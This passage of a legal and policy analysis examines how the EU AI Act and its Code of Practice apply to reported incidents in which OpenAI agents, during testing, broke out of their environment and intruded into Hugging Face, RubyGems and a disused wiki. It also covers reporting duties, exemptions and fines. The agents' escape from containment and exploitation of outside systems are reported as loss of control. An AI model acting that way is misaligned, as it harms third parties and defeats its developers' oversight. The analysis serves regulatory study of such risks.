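Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained access to three outside organisations, had both informed them before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office therefore knew about the Hugging Face intrusion by 21 July. The exact date matters because the Code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn that their model was involved.

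The Office seems to have learned of other incidents from outsiders. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Accounts conflict over a third case, in which agents took over a disused German wiki. TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier would not say when the Commission received the report.

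#### Cyber offence or loss of control?

Loss of control fits better than cyber offence. The models acted against their developer's intentions, no malicious person was involved, and OpenAI could not keep them inside the environment it had built. The entry on cyber offence concerns models that enable attacks, and its wording on lower barriers implies a human attacker. An intrusion into one company also may not count as "large-scale".

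But the intrusion is also strong evidence to consider in assessing cyber risk. A model that finds unknown flaws and exploits them without help could presumably do the same for a criminal who asked it to. OpenAI should therefore use the incident both to decide which cyber tier its models have reached and to test its assumptions about control. Other signatories with similarly capable models have reason to do the same, since the Code requires them to consider serious incidents involving similar models.

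The known damage from the incident seems too small for a "significant impact on the Union market", but the definition concerns risk, so the damage that could have happened matters more. Many companies build products on files they download from Hugging Face. If the models had altered those files, the damage could have spread down the value chain, as Article 3(65) describes. The AI Office could reasonably expect OpenAI's next assessment to include a scenario like this.

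#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "serious incidents", which Article 3(49), as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, defines by results such as a death or serious harm to property. A break-in to obtain test answers does not easily fit any of the listed results. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious provider risks little by filing one.

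A more basic objection is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market. Küsters concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because it happened in an internal test of an unreleased model. Constantin mentions lawyers who make a similar argument. Herbosch (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

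GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement seems to be the best argument for a duty to report. If Sol was already on the market when the intrusion happened, the exemption for unreleased models would not cover it, even though OpenAI says the unreleased model was mainly responsible. Küsters would have a much stronger case if the unreleased model had acted alone.

The duty to assess risks is harder to avoid than the duty to report incidents, because Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI could reply that this means further development of a model already on the market, which is a possible reading but fits badly with the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run. Companies that have signed the Code have also agreed to act before continuing to develop a model whose risks they find unacceptable.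 Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents during pre-release testing, which would be easier than waiting for a court to do so.

### Whose definitions does the Office enforce?

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Under the Code, providers justify criteria that they set themselves, and many of their choices look technical but are value judgements. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals of dangerous requests as successes in its tests, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but a company that counted refusals as failures could report a much lower capability from the same answers.

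She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Providers would have to state what they chose at each point and why, but they would not have to make any particular choice. This would work well for tiers and baselines, because the Office could immediately see that one company compared its model with the tools of 2021 and another with a free competitor. It would not help if every provider made the same lenient choice.

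Martino Lena is right about the present position, but she understates the Office's power to change it. The Commission has several ways to impose its own reading, and each has a drawback:

- **Guidelines** are the quickest. The Commission could publish an indicative scale of harm or a recommended baseline within months, though neither would be binding.
- **An amended Code** could turn that guidance into commitments, but companies can refuse to sign the new version.
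- **Harmonised standards** give providers a strong incentive through the presumption of conformity. They usually take several years and involve a lot of people from industry, so they might reproduce the problem that critics complain about.
- **Binding commitments** under Article 93 affect only one provider, but they can be very specific. Company C could commit to treating its top cyber tier as reached at a 20% success rate, and the Commission could then enforce that figure.
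- **The courts** have the last word, but only when somebody brings a case, which would probably take years.

Guidelines followed by binding commitments seem the most promising combination, because the Commission controls the guidelines and can negotiate the commitments. The Office also influences providers informally, since its requests show them which matters it considers important. Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more of these requests.

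### Could a fine rest on such open wording?

The EU law principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations and foresee the consequences of breaking them. Courts apply it strictly to penalties. A provider fined for misreading "systemic" would invoke this principle and quote the critics who call Article 3(65) vague.

Companies can still be fined under broadly worded rules. EU competition law prohibits, in very general terms, agreements that restrict competition, and the Commission has imposed billions of euros in fines under it. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped companies run cartels. No EU court had yet ruled on a consultancy in that position, but the Court held that the firm could have foreseen the result, if necessary by taking legal advice. AI companies also have lawyers, and they chose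 to enter a regulated market.

The comparison only goes so far, because competition law has decades of decisions that explain its general terms. Article 3(65) has none. The outcome would therefore depend on what the provider did:

- A provider that never assessed help with biological weapons could hardly claim surprise, even if it had not signed the Code, since recital 110 names the risk.
- Company A would have a good defence if it had made a fair comparison with other image models. The Commission would have to show at least negligence, and it is difficult to call a company negligent for adopting one of several reasonable readings, especially when the Commission's own guidelines tie systemic risk to the most advanced models.
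- Company C is somewhere in between. The Commission could not fine it simply for accepting a 5% yearly chance of an attack, because no rule sets a lower figure. It would have a stronger case if C's tiers contradicted its own estimates, or if C had ignored its own Framework.

A fine for withholding information or blocking an evaluation would raise few of these problems, because the provider would know exactly what the Commission had asked for. The same is largely true of a fine for disobeying an order under Article 93, although the provider could still argue that the order relied on a wrong reading of "systemic". The Commission's first fine will therefore probably be for one of these failures.

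OpenAI could also argue that a fine over the Hugging Face intrusion would be retroactive if it punished conduct before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied to its newer models in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on what OpenAI did afterwards, such as failing to correct a faulty risk assessment or giving an incomplete answer to the questions it received in the autumn.
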